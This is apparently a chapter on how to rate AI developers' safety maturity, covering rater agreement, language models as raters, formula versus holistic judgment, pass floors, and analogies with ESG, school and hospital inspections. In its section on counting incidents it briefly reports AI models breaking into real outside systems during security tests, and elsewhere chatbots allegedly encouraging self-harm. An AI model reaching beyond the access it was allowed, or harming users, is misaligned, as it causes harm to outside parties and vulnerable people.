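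### Agreement in assessments of AI

Outsiders can't calculate the reliability of SaferAI's ratings or the AI Safety Index, because neither publisher has released separate scores from independent raters. Wang and colleagues used their scorers' disagreements to make the criteria more specific, which probably improved them. But agreement after such revisions can't show how well a new pair of raters would agree.

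The Future of Life Institute could publish an intraclass correlation for each domain without revealing who gave which grade. With nine companies and a few reviewers per domain, the estimates would be rough, but readers would learn whether a gap of a few hundredths of a point is meaningful. An organizer only needs to record each rater's first scores. In *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (2026), a panel scored software vendors from 1 to 10 on nine dimensions, but nobody kept the individual scores, so the reliability could not be calculated.

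Some evidence comes from a narrower task. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors scored 30 security controls from 0 to 3. They gave identical scores to 60% and came within one level on 97%, though two people choosing levels at random would come that close 62.5% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement, was 0.58 or 0.73, depending on how heavily it penalized large disagreements. The higher value is close to what an intraclass correlation would give.

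The assessors disagreed mostly about controls that the documentation described but that had no separate file to inspect. Larkfield's board review, with its written rule and missing minutes, is this kind of case. The assessors gave doubtful cases the lower score.

Experts can also disagree because they want different things. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) had three experts evaluate the safety of AI in mental health. On boundaries and ethical disclaimers, a single expert's reliability was 0.09, and averaging all three raised it only to 0.22. When one expert scored high, the others tended to score low, because they held different views about what AI should do there.

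The Spearman-Brown formula treats differences between raters as noise. But if experts belong to rival camps, the average depends on how many members of each camp the organizer invited. The gap between Soares' verdicts and the points-based grades in 2023 suggests that AI safety has such camps. A divided panel should publish the spread of its grades as well as the average.

### Language models as raters

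Language models could provide extra ratings at very little cost. The closest test on safety documents is *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives* (Semitsu, Kiribuchi and Zenitani, 2026), from Japan's AI Safety Institute. Five models compared a British research agenda with nine other policy documents, scoring the similarity of each pair from 0 to 5 on 15 subjects, such as safety testing and information sharing. Three AI safety researchers scored two of the nine pairs in the same way.

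The models differed from the researchers by between one and two points on average, which is a lot on this scale. The researchers agreed better with one another, with standard deviations generally within 1. But scores of 2, 3 and 4 have a standard deviation of 1, so two researchers could still differ by two points. The researchers also worked from the same extracts and summaries, much as members of an interview panel all hear the same answers.

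The choice of model changed the results substantially, and Semitsu and colleagues recommend combining several. Combining them will help less if the models make the same mistakes, as they may after training on much of the same text. All five were open-weight models, some small, and stronger ones might agree more closely with the researchers. The task also differed from rating a developer, since two documents can be very similar and equally poor.

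Results on other material vary widely. In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026), two language models graded AI systems' responses and agreed with human raters about as well as the humans agreed with each other. One of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, refused to score 12 of the sampled responses.

*Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reported a much worse result. Pairs of trained people graded 61 documents with an intraclass correlation of 0.56 and a weighted kappa of 0.21. The model's kappa with the two sets of human ratings was −0.40 and −0.21. The model graded too generously, but that alone would not push kappa below zero, so it must also have tended to give higher grades to documents that people marked down.

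*Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (2026) likewise notes that models tend to give higher scores than experts do, and treats their scores as useful for ranking applications but not for judging an application's absolute quality. Larkfield's organizers therefore shouldn't let a model decide whether the company passes a fixed mark. They could have a model score the dossier after the experts finish, and ask the experts to look again at any item where its score differs from theirs by two levels or more. This might catch a sentence that all three experts overlooked, but it won't reveal that the board's minutes are missing if the dossier doesn't mention them.

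## Combining ratings by rule or by judgment

Once Larkfield's three experts have rated every item, they can reach a verdict by discussion or by applying a rule that combines the ratings. In research on hiring, university admissions and psychiatric diagnosis, formulas have usually predicted outcomes at least as well as experts who combined the information in their heads. But the most common formula is an average, which can hide the kind of weakness that matters most in safety.

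### What the formula replaces

A formula still needs people to supply the numbers. *A Tutorial on Mechanical Decision-Making for Personnel and Educational Selection* (Meijer, Neumann and colleagues, 2020) stresses that collecting information and combining it are separate steps, and that a formula replaces human judgment only in the second. For example, an employer can add an interviewer's subjective rating to a test score. The Apgar score works similarly. Someone examines a newborn, gives 0, 1 or 2 for each of heart rate, breathing, reflexes, muscle tone and color, and adds up the five numbers.

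People can be good at rating individual features and still be bad at combining those ratings. The psychologist Robyn Dawes describes an example in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). Expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, coded the features of each biopsy and then rated the overall severity of each case. All the patients later died, and the overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long they survived. But a formula that used the features the doctors had coded did predict survival time.

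### Equal weights

The psychologist Paul Meehl started this line of research with a 1954 book that reviewed about 20 comparisons between human forecasts, mostly by clinical psychologists, and forecasts from simple statistical formulas. The outcomes ranged from academic success to violence. Kahneman and Klein write in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that the formulas were more accurate in almost every case, even though they used only part of the clinicians' information. A larger review by Grove and colleagues in 2000 covered many kinds of decision and found formulas about 10% more accurate on average. That is a modest gain, but a formula also takes almost no effort to apply, and outsiders can check the result.

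Researchers usually calculated the weights in such formulas from past cases with known outcomes, which nobody can do yet for AI developers. But Dawes found that the exact weights matter little. The table shows average validities from four of the studies he summarized. For the imitation column, researchers worked out how much weight each judge typically gave each piece of information and applied those same weights to every case. For the last column, they fitted weights to known outcomes and estimated how well those weights would predict new cases.

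| What the judges predicted | Judges | Formula imitating the judge | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Students' grades (judges in Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Students' grades (judges in Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Equal weights beat the judges in all four studies and the fitted weights in three. Fitted weights partly reflect chance features of the cases used to fit them, so they need a lot of data. Dawes put this at 15 or 20 cases per item. For SaferAI's 65 items, that would mean about 1,000 developers with known outcomes.

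Equal weights do well because different sensible weights give similar totals. Suppose one organizer counts testing double and another counts security double. If the ratings for testing and security are equally spread out and have a correlation of *r*, then:

correlation between the two totals = (4 + 5*r*) / (5 + 4*r*)

The totals correlate at 0.80 even when testing and security are unrelated, and at 0.93 when the correlation *r* between testing and security is 0.5. Adding more items that tend to rise and fall together makes the choice of weights matter even less.

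This works only if a higher score on each item predicts a better outcome whatever the company's other scores are. Scores on the items also need a similar spread, because an item on which nearly every company scores zero will hardly affect the ranking, whatever its official weight. Meijer and colleagues cite a 2017 finding that adding weak items to a strong one can lower validity if the items overlap. An organizer should therefore drop any item that would deserve only a tiny weight.

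Equal weights can also settle a dispute between people who want different things. In 1974, Denver's police wanted a bullet more likely to stop an attacker from shooting back, while civil liberties groups objected to the injuries it would cause. Both sides hired ballistics experts and argued over particular bullets. The researchers Hammond and Adelman instead asked the policymakers which qualities mattered and had ballistics experts rate each bullet on those qualities. The policymakers couldn't agree on the weights, so Hammond and Adelman made them equal. The chosen bullet was better at stopping an attacker than the existing one and less likely to injure people, and the city council accepted it. Dawes notes that only eight bullets were worth considering, because each of the others had an alternative that was at least as good on every quality. Rating the qualities separately may have helped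 more than weighting them equally.

### The comparison in hiring and admissions

*Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) combined 17 studies covering 25 samples of workers or students. Each study compared how well a rule and holistic judgment predicted the same outcome. The judges had all the information the rule used, and in many cases more. They also knew the jobs and organizations in question.

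The table gives the average validities. The first column for rules estimates how well they would predict with the best possible weights. The last column uses a stricter correction to estimate how well weights fitted to one group would work for another.

| Outcome | Samples | Rule | Holistic judgment | Rule, stricter correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 9 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Advancement at work | 5 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
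| Performance in job training | 2 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.31 |
| Grade point average | 6 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| Other academic outcomes | 3 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Under the stricter correction, rules no longer do better than judges for advancement or the other academic outcomes, but they never do worse. Before any correction, judges did better in only one of the 25 samples, a group of 38 graduate students.

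Kuncel and colleagues' headline gain of more than 50% is for job performance, where 0.44 is 57% higher than 0.28. That gain may be too large. They list the result of every sample, and averaging those results by sample size reproduces their uncorrected figures for the other four outcomes, but for job performance it gives 0.38 for rules instead of the published 0.47. Unless the list contains a misprint, the uncorrected gain is about a third.

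The most useful figures for an assessment of AI developers come from five of the nine job performance samples, in which the rule weighted every item equally. Because the rule used no fitted weights, the results need no correction. Average validity across these samples is 0.32 for the rule and 0.22 for holistic judgment.

### How judges lose accuracy

One reason is that judges are inconsistent. A judge may give past achievements a lot of weight for one applicant and little for the next, or reach a different conclusion about the same applicant on another day. Adjusting the weights would help if judges knew when to do it, but in Dawes's table the formulas that imitated judges were more accurate than the judges themselves. In the study of neurosis and psychosis, 29 clinicians diagnosed 861 patients from a personality test, and 26 of the clinicians were less accurate than the formulas that imitated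 them. Each formula used the clinician's usual weights and differed only in applying them the same way to every patient.

Irrelevant details also influence judges. In *Belief in the unstructured interview*, Dana, Dawes and Peterson (2013) asked 76 students to interview another student for 20 minutes and predict that student's grades for one semester. Before predicting, the interviewers learned the student's earlier grade average and heard that it was the best statistical predictor. Most also predicted the grades of a second student they had not met.

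The predictions correlated with the actual grades at 0.31 after an interview and 0.61 without one. Using the earlier average as the prediction would have given 0.65. The interviewers apparently paid less attention to this good predictor because they had so much else to think about.

Some of the interviewers spoke to a student who answered at random in the second half of the interview, saying yes or no according to the first letters of the last two words in each question. Those interviewers rated the information at least as useful as the others did, and their predictions were no worse.

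The harm did not recur in a second experiment, in which 64 students watched recorded interviews instead of conducting them. Their predictions had a validity of 0.28 with an interview and 0.26 without. Earlier grades were also a weaker predictor for the students in those recordings. The first experiment had only seven semesters' grades to predict and the second had eight, so the exact figures could easily have been different. The safest conclusion is that the interviews did not improve the predictions and may have made them worse.

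In a later study by Kausel and colleagues, described in Scientific American, hiring managers chose between pairs of profiles based on real airline employees. All the managers saw test scores, and some also saw interview scores. Meijer and colleagues cite the study, together with the work on grades, as evidence that weak information can dilute good information.

Interviewers can also build a convincing story from a misunderstanding. Dana and colleagues describe a job applicant who impressed a panel with her composure after arriving 25 minutes late. She was calm because she had the wrong time and thought she was five minutes early. Nobody asked her about it, and she got the job. At Larkfield, the head of safety may seem calm about the next release because the tests went well, or because nobody has told them about a bad result.

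The two hours of interviews at Larkfield are still useful because only the staff can explain what happened to the board's minutes. The experts should use what they learn to rate the relevant items. If they let a general impression of the company influence the verdict, they risk repeating the students' mistake.

### What a formula can miss

Meehl himself raised a famous objection to formulas. A formula may predict from a man's habits that he will go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who knows he broke his leg this morning will predict better. Similarly, an assessor might discover that Larkfield deleted a failed test from its report. No item covers that, so an average of the ratings would not reflect it.

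Meehl argued that if people were good at spotting decisive facts, they would beat the formulas overall, and they don't. Dana and colleagues object that this argument treats all errors as equally important. An assessor who ranks several ordinary companies slightly wrong but catches the one that falsifies its tests may be more useful than a formula with higher validity. Dana and colleagues nevertheless doubt that interviewers can reliably tell decisive facts from false alarms.

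Defenders of holistic judgment also argue that qualities interact. In a summary that appears in Decision Science News' *If you make hiring or admissions decisions, read this*, Highhouse and Kostek describe the belief that only expert intuition can grasp how a person's attributes form a whole. An experiment from 1961 suggests that adding qualities together can still give accurate estimates despite some interactions. Researchers calculated a value for each ellipse by multiplying its size, shape and shade in pairs and adding the three products. People who learned the task with feedback after every trial made estimates that had an average correlation of 0.84 with the values. A plain sum of the three qualities had a correlation of 0.97, because more of any quality never lowered the value.

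Kuncel and colleagues also cite a 2008 review which found that experts' insights usually add little or nothing to what a weighted sum already predicts. But a correlation describes performance across all cases, so a formula can do very well on average and still be badly wrong about an unusual case, such as a company with excellent tests and no means of acting on the results.

The last argument concerns tacit expertise, meaning knowledge that experts use but can't easily put into words. Kahneman and Klein describe neonatal intensive care nurses who recognized dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive, but could not at first say how. Researchers questioned them about particular babies and found a range of signs. Some were missing from the medical literature and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults, so a checklist written from textbooks would have left them out.

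Overall judgments are also useful in hiring. *A meta-analysis of the relationship between individual assessments and job performance* (2015) combined 39 studies in which an assessor used several methods and then judged the applicant as a whole. The assessors' recommendations were useful predictors. Kuncel and colleagues also found that holistic judgments had predictive value, with a validity of 0.28. An organizer might still reject holistic judgment because a rule is usually better.

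### When intuition deserves trust

Although Kahneman studied errors of intuition and Klein studied experts who got things right, they agreed on two conditions for believing an expert. The environment must be regular enough to offer reliable clues, and the expert must have had enough practice to learn them. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, add that experience teaches people only if it gives them immediate, accurate feedback. For example, a nurse sees many sick babies and soon learns which of them had an infection. Forecasting long-term political events meets neither of Kahneman and Klein's conditions, and in one large study experts did no better at it than untrained newspaper readers.

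A verdict on an AI developer's safety maturity looks more like the political forecast. An assessor who calls a company mature may wait years to find out whether it keeps its commitments, and if the company hides a failure, the assessor may never find out. There are also few companies to learn from, and they keep changing.

People can be expert in one part of their job but not in another. Auditors, for example, can be skilled with hard figures such as unpaid invoices but much weaker at noticing signs of fraud. An engineer who has run hundreds of model tests, and has often learned within days that one was broken, may well sense that Larkfield's test is too easy before being able to explain why. But the engineer has had no comparable practice at predicting whether a chief executive will delay a launch. Larkfield's organizers therefore have good reason to trust the engineer's rating of the tests,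 but much less reason to trust their verdict on the company.

Confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is sound. As a young officer in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell how each would do. The training school's results showed that the assessments had almost no validity, but he still felt certain about each new candidate.

### Delaying the overall judgment

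Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony later proposed a compromise called the mediating assessments protocol, which keeps the holistic verdict but postpones it. They explain it in *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review.

The decision makers first choose a few qualities that the decision depends on. They then rate each one from the evidence about it, without letting one rating influence another. They discuss the overall decision only when they can see all the ratings together. They may stop early if they find a deal-breaker, such as accounting fraud at a company they were planning to buy. They rate the make-or-break qualities first, since the price of a new technology hardly matters if it doesn't work.

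At Larkfield, the experts would rate testing, safeguards, security and the power to stop a release one at a time. Nobody could share an overall impression of the company until they had finished. This should reduce halo error and make it harder for an early opinion to sway the group.

The protocol's designers advise against fixed weights, mainly because executives dislike them and a formula doesn't allow for interactions among the qualities. Following that advice may make executives more willing to adopt the protocol, but the final step then relies on the kind of judgment that did worse than rules in Kuncel and colleagues' data.

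The designers offer two pieces of direct evidence. In 1956, Kahneman replaced the Israeli army's overall ratings of recruits with separate scores for six traits, such as punctuality and sense of duty. The average of the six scores predicted performance better than the intuitive ratings had. An intuitive rating made after the six scores was also useful, and combining it with the average gave the best predictions. The other evidence comes from a venture capital firm that adopted the protocol. Its members believe they save time and have made several better investments, but the designers say that measuring the effects will take years.

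The army result supports delaying the overall judgment, but it also supports including that judgment in a formula. Meijer and colleagues describe this option, in which the expert's overall rating becomes one more item in the formula. They report that it generally makes predictions neither better nor worse, unless the overall rating gets a lot of weight. It gives experts some say, which may make them more willing to use a formula.

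Kuncel and colleagues suggest other compromises. Experts could start from the formula's score and make limited adjustments, or the organizers could report both the score and the experts' verdict. Experts who depart from the formula should write down why, so that someone can later check whether the departures helped. Larkfield's organizers could require each departure to cite a specific fact that the other two experts can verify, such as the deleted test, rather than a general feeling that the company deserves better.

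### Three developers under three rules

Imagine that experts have rated three invented developers from 0 to 4 on five items.

| Item | Birchall | Corran | Dunmere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Testing models | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Safeguards | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Protecting model weights | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Stopping a release | 0 | 3 | 2 |

Birchall has the best tests in the industry, but nobody there can stop a release. The organizers could combine these ratings with an equal-weight average or with a minimum rule, under which a company's score is its lowest rating. They could also use an average with required floors. In this example, a company that scores below 2 for either testing or stopping a release fails, whatever its average.

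| Rule | Birchall | Corran | Dunmere | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight average | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.0 | Birchall, Corran, Dunmere |
| Minimum | 0 | 1 | 2 | Dunmere, Corran, Birchall |
| Average with floors | Fails | 2.8 | 2.0 | Corran, Dunmere; Birchall fails |

A different company ranks first under each rule. SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute both rely on averages, so a developer like Birchall could do well in either format.

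Giving more weight to the power to stop a release doesn't solve the problem. If that item counts double, Birchall's average falls to 2.7, behind Corran but well ahead of Dunmere. Birchall drops below Dunmere only if the item counts for more than the other four combined, and at that weight the others would hardly affect anyone's score.

Averaging ratings makes sense when strength on one item can make up for weakness on another. This is often true in hiring, where a brilliant programmer may be worth employing despite poor presentation skills. It is also true of safeguards that do the same job, since a strong filter on a model's answers can partly compensate for weak monitoring of its users. But testing a model and stopping its release are successive steps, and a company needs both, so strength in one does not make up for weakness in the other.

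Suppose one company's tests catch a dangerous model 90% of the time, but management acts on only 10% of the warnings. At another company, both figures are 50%. The two companies have the same average. But if the steps are independent, the first company stops 9% of its dangerous releases and the second stops 25%:

0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09

0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25

Floors matter less when the items rise and fall together. A newborn with no heartbeat is unlikely to have strong reflexes and good color, so the Apgar score can safely be a sum. A developer's scores can diverge much more. Good tests cost money but impress outsiders, whereas giving someone the power to stop a release means management may be overruled on a launch. A company could easily want good tests without wanting to give anyone that power.

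The minimum rule treats every item as more necessary than it is. It ranks Dunmere above Corran because Corran has one low rating, for identifying risks, even though Corran is better on every other item. The rule is also very sensitive to rating errors. Suppose a company deserves a 2 on all five items and each rating has a 20% chance of being a point too low. The chance that at least one rating is too low, which is enough to lower the company's score, is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. With floors on only two items, the chance of an undeserved failure is 36%. If three experts rate those two items independently and the organizers use the middle rating for each, it drops to about 20%.

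Organizers should therefore set few floors, and only for weaknesses that nothing else can make up for. They should also spend extra time on the evidence for those items and publish the average next to any failure, so that readers can see both that Birchall scored 3.2 and that it failed because nobody can stop a release.

Assessors have to set the floors, or minimum passing scores, before they see any company. Otherwise the floors become another way of acting on an impression. The level of each floor is a judgment about acceptable risk, because there are too few outcomes to calculate it from. Larkfield scored 2 for stopping a release, so it would pass with a floor of 2, but with a floor of 3 it would fail until it produced a dated record of the board's last review.

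## How far evidence from hiring applies to companies

Most of the advice so far comes from studies that recorded people's later performance. Larkfield is a company, and nobody has yet shown that assessments of AI developers predict the developers' later behavior. Research on professionals who rate schools, hospitals and large firms provides some evidence on rating organizations, but it mostly measures whether raters agree.

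### Too few developers

McDaniel and colleagues had job performance data on 25,244 people who had been interviewed, whereas Stelling and colleagues rated twelve developers and the Future of Life Institute graded nine. If an assessment of developers were as valid as the average structured interview (0.42), the validity measured in samples of twelve would fall between −0.20 and 0.80 about 19 times in 20. To have a good chance of detecting the gap found in hiring, 0.42 against 0.19, researchers would need about 240 developers for each format. They would need fewer if they rated the same developers in both formats, but still more than twelve.

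Catastrophes can't supply the data either, although these assessments exist to prevent them. If none happens, every developer has the same outcome and there is nothing for the scores to correlate with. A clean record wouldn't prove much anyway. If twelve developers each ran an 8% risk of catastrophe every year, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none in three years:

(1 − 0.08)³⁶ = 0.05

Researchers therefore need to measure a more common outcome as a substitute for the rare one. Hiring studies have a milder version of this problem, because they usually measure job performance by a supervisor's opinion. But a supervisor watches the employee for months, and the substitutes available for AI developers have worse flaws.

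### Counting incidents

One possible outcome is the number of safety incidents at each company. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The instructions described a simulation, but a configuration error had left the models connected to the internet. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express' *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) reported similar cases, which Meta and Google confirmed. Ranking the three developers from fewest incidents to most would put Meta first and Anthropic last, the reverse of their order in the AI Safety Index.

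That ranking could be right, but an incident can be counted only if the company notices it and reports it. Suppose one developer has five incidents and finds and reports four of them, while a more careless developer has 20 and finds and reports one. The careless developer would look four times as safe. A developer that runs no security tests will have no incidents of this kind to report.

Evidence from lawsuits depends less on a company's honesty, but the number of lawsuits depends on the company's size. The Future of Life Institute describes a growing number of wrongful-death claims against companies including OpenAI and Google, over chatbots that allegedly encouraged users to harm themselves. A company with hundreds of millions of users will probably face more such claims than a small one, even if its model is safer.

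Incidents can also affect the scores that researchers want to test. In summer 2026, the Index added an indicator on how companies handle harm that their systems cause or allegedly cause. If a reviewer lowers a company's grade because of an incident and a researcher then counts the same incident as the outcome, the grade and the outcome will correlate even if the grade predicted nothing. The break-ins avoid this problem because the Index stopped collecting evidence on June 3 and Anthropic made its first disclosure on July 30. A fair test would use only incidents disclosed after the Index stopped collecting evidence, and an outside body would have to search every developer's records equally hard.

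### Promises kept, dropped and rewritten

Outsiders can check some promises without the company's help. The best known are the pledges to pause, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided by the summer of 2026. If earlier assessments predicted conduct well, they might have given some warning of this.

The rankings did not predict that companies would retreat from their pledges. SaferAI scores companies partly on whether they promise to halt development when their safeguards fall short. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI shared the top score of 50% on this item, and all but xAI are on the institute's list of companies that retreated. xAI had little to retreat from, because it had said only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system". The four companies on the list hold the top four places in the Index, partly because a company can only weaken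 a pledge it has made, and Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek have not published a safety framework.

Anthropic provides the only clean before-and-after test, because SaferAI scored the version of Anthropic's policy that the company replaced on February 24, 2026. When SaferAI scored Google DeepMind's framework, it already included a clause allowing the company to take competitors' risks into account.

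In Anthropic's case, the assessors' comments were more informative than the score. Stelling and colleagues pointed out that the old policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival developed dangerous capabilities without equivalent protection. They were still writing when Anthropic dropped its pledge, but the clause was already public. According to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the clause in the first version of the policy applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version extended it to any competitor about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without similar safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive gave much the same reason for dropping the pledge, saying it made no sense to make unilateral commitments if competitors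 were "blazing ahead".

People disagree about whether Anthropic broke a promise. Williams and Freund think the company gave the impression that its pledge was binding and failed to correct it. But they also think the pledge was always conditional, and they note that Anthropic did not lower any of its existing protections. They were unhappy with the change at first, then decided that an honest revision was better than a pledge the company wouldn't keep. One researcher might record this case as a broken commitment and another as a permitted revision, and they would then calculate different validities from the same scores.

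Even a perfect record of keeping promises may not mean much. Under Anthropic's old policy, a model that reached a higher threshold would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause, which gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had reached one. A developer could avoid ever having to pause this way and still appear to have kept its promise. Anthropic cited this incentive as a reason for changing the policy. Companies also choose what to promise, so one that makes two easy promises and keeps both will have a better record than one that makes ten hard promises and keeps eight.

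Small promises with dates would be more useful. Anthropic now promises a report on its risks every three to six months, Microsoft promises to re-evaluate its models at least every six months, and G42 promises an annual external audit. Larkfield's experts could predict whether the board committee will leave minutes of its next review. Ten such predictions for each of twelve developers would give 120 outcomes, but a company that misses one deadline is more likely to miss others. If outcomes within a company correlate at 0.3, the 120 are worth only about 32 independent ones:

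120 / (1 + 9 × 0.3) = 32

They would also mostly show whether a company is organized. It could publish every report on time and still release a dangerous model.

### A company is harder to interview

An interviewer meets the whole candidate, but the experts assessing Larkfield meet only two of its 300 employees. They also have less time than hospital inspectors in England. HSJ, a magazine for health service managers, reports that around 30 inspectors typically spend three to four days at a single-site hospital trust, or about 90 person-days, while the three experts at Larkfield have nine. A hospital is far bigger, but Larkfield also has separate teams for testing, security and product, and a good impression of one team is weak evidence about the others.

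A company's people and rules also change. If the head of safety resigns a week after the interview, the company may handle the next disputed test result differently. Anthropic lists four versions of its policy that took effect between February 24 and May 26, 2026. Google DeepMind and xAI both revised their frameworks while SaferAI was assessing them, so the team had to rescore parts of them. In February 2025, xAI committed to having outside teams test its safeguards. By August it said only that it "may" give vetted outsiders unredacted versions of its publications. When a company's later conduct doesn't match its score, the assessors may have been wrong, or the company may have changed.

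The jobs are also unusually complex. Huffcutt and Murphy cite evidence that some kinds of structured interview work less well for highly complex positions, as the earlier figures for situational questions suggest. They think better design could help. Imagined scenarios would have to be as complicated as the job, and questions about past events might need to cover the company's financial or legal position at the time. For example, Larkfield's experts could ask how much money the company had left in March, when the chief executive launched on time despite a worrying test result. A launch by a company weeks from bankruptcy is weaker evidence of how it will behave when it has money.

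### How professionals rate large firms

Investors already buy ESG ratings, which score a whole company's environmental, social and governance performance. In *Aggregate Confusion* (2022), Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon compared the scores that six agencies gave the same 924 firms. The correlation between pairs of agencies averaged 0.54 and ranged from 0.38 to 0.71.

Credit ratings from different agencies correlate at 0.99. Berg and colleagues explain that creditworthiness is fairly clearly defined as the probability of default, and that companies report their finances under mature standards. ESG performance has no agreed definition, and companies have wide discretion over what to report. Safety maturity is much more like ESG performance in both respects.

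Berg and colleagues sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories and calculated how much of the disagreement came from each of three sources.

| Source | Example | Share of disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | One agency judges labor practices by staff turnover, another by court cases | 56% |
| Scope | One agency counts lobbying, another ignores it | 38% |
| Weights | Two agencies count both subjects but differ on which matters more | 6% |

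The shares of the disagreement depend on how the researchers matched the indicators. If they had matched only identical indicators, all the disagreement would have counted as scope. But the results were similar with a different set of categories and with data from a later year.

Agreeing on weights would therefore achieve little, which fits Dawes' finding that different sensible weights give similar totals. A common list of items would remove the differences in scope, but most of the disagreement would remain. This strengthens the case for anchored scales that name the evidence, such as a dated record of a release review, because two experts who both rate "governance" could otherwise be looking at different things. The ESG agencies agreed least on governance, with an average correlation of 0.30, compared with 0.53 on the environment. This is worrying for assessments of AI developers, which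 depend heavily on who makes the developer's decisions and who can overrule them.

Disagreements about scope also affect assessments of AI developers, as Meta's different positions in SaferAI's ratings and AI Lab Watch showed. Mistral, which came last in the Index, told Axios that the Index penalizes companies that release their model weights. It argued that these companies' customers can build in the safety controls they need. Better measurement can't settle whether those controls should count toward Mistral's grade.

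The agencies also showed a halo effect, which explained 15% of the variation in category scores after allowing for the firm and the category. Berg and colleagues suspect that the way agencies organize their work contributes to it. If one analyst covers everything about a firm, for example, their overall opinion of the firm can easily influence every score. This is another reason to have each expert cover the same subjects for every developer.

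None of this shows which agency is right. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) find some signal in the scores despite the disagreement, especially in their relationship with stock returns, but stock returns don't measure how a company behaves. They also oppose standardizing the ratings because it would "set in stone an imperfect measure". That is a good argument against forcing every assessor of AI developers to use SaferAI's items, but a weaker one against fixing the items within one panel, which can revise them for its next assessment.

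### Two inspectors in one school

The closest test of a rapid assessment comes from Ofsted, which inspects schools in England. Ofsted's *Do two inspectors inspecting the same school make consistent decisions?* (2017) describes pairs of inspectors who judged the same primary school on the same day. All the schools were already rated "good". Each inspector had to decide whether the school was still good or needed a full inspection because it might have declined or might now be outstanding. The two inspectors met the headteacher together, then worked separately and emailed their verdicts to a regional office before comparing notes.

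The inspectors agreed at 22 of 24 schools (92%). Chance would have produced agreement at about 45% of schools, given how often the inspectors chose each verdict, and Ofsted calculated a weighted kappa of 0.795. This is high agreement for a one-day visit, especially as the inspectors often followed different routes. At one school, an inspector became concerned about child protection after the chair of governors gave unconvincing answers. The other inspector developed the same concern later, partly because pupils had mentioned bullying.

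Ofsted wanted about 80 schools in the study and arranged 54 inspections, but refusals by headteachers, staff shortages and other problems left 26, and two of those dropped out of the analysis. With 24 schools, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 74% to 98%. The study also included only schools with 250 to 500 pupils, and only Ofsted's own inspectors, not the ones it hires on contract.

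Some inspectors may not have judged independently either. Schools Week's *Ofsted double inspection pilot thwarted after inspectors spoke frequently* reports that in an earlier trial at seven schools, two pairs of inspectors gave a shared verdict. In the main study, an observer at one school saw the inspectors work together and discuss their decision before making it.

The inspectors' notes from during the day may be more useful to Larkfield's experts than the final figure. Inspectors recorded their views at three points. At the first, usually mid-morning, 5 of the 20 pairs with both views recorded disagreed, but most of those five agreed by the end of the day. Ofsted concludes that the opening meeting with a school's leaders isn't enough for consistent judgments, and that inspectors agreed later because they had checked what the leaders said against other evidence. If Larkfield's experts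 heard only from the head of safety, they would have only the equivalent of that opening meeting.

Ofsted tested only whether its inspectors agreed with each other, but its follow-up inspections suggest how to test accuracy as well. At eight schools, both inspectors wanted more evidence that the school was still good, and a full inspection then lowered the rating of six of them. That is encouraging, although Ofsted carried out both stages. It did not fully inspect the 13 schools that passed, so nobody knows how many of them should have failed. Someone could run a better version of this test on AI developers by thoroughly auditing several of them after a rapid assessment, including some that scored well.

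### Hospitals and nursing homes

In *Are inspectors' assessments reliable?*, Boyd, Addicott and colleagues (2016) asked 286 hospital inspectors in England to rate ten short extracts from inspection reports on a four-level scale from "inadequate" to "outstanding", and to say which of five areas, such as safety or leadership, each extract concerned. Boyd and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which adjusts for agreement expected by chance and equals 1 when everyone agrees. They also simulated panels of five inspectors, mostly using majority votes.

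| Judgment | Individual inspectors | Simulated panels of five |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Area | 0.34 | 0.55 |

Inspectors agreed much more on how good something was than on what it was an example of. Leadership caused the most trouble, and one medical director wondered which level of the organization it referred to. An item on leadership at Larkfield would have to specify whether it refers to the safety team, the executives or the board. The extracts were also an easy test of agreement, because in a real inspection, inspectors may find different evidence as well as interpret it differently.

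Inspectors who agreed on the facts could still disagree about what a rating should measure. One department had had three serious, preventable incidents in six months. One member of the inspection team couldn't see how anybody could call it good, while another thought its measures to prevent a repeat were the best they had ever seen. Official policy was to rate current quality, but some inspectors gave credit for improvement anyway. Larkfield's experts would face the same choice if the company started keeping minutes the week before they arrived.

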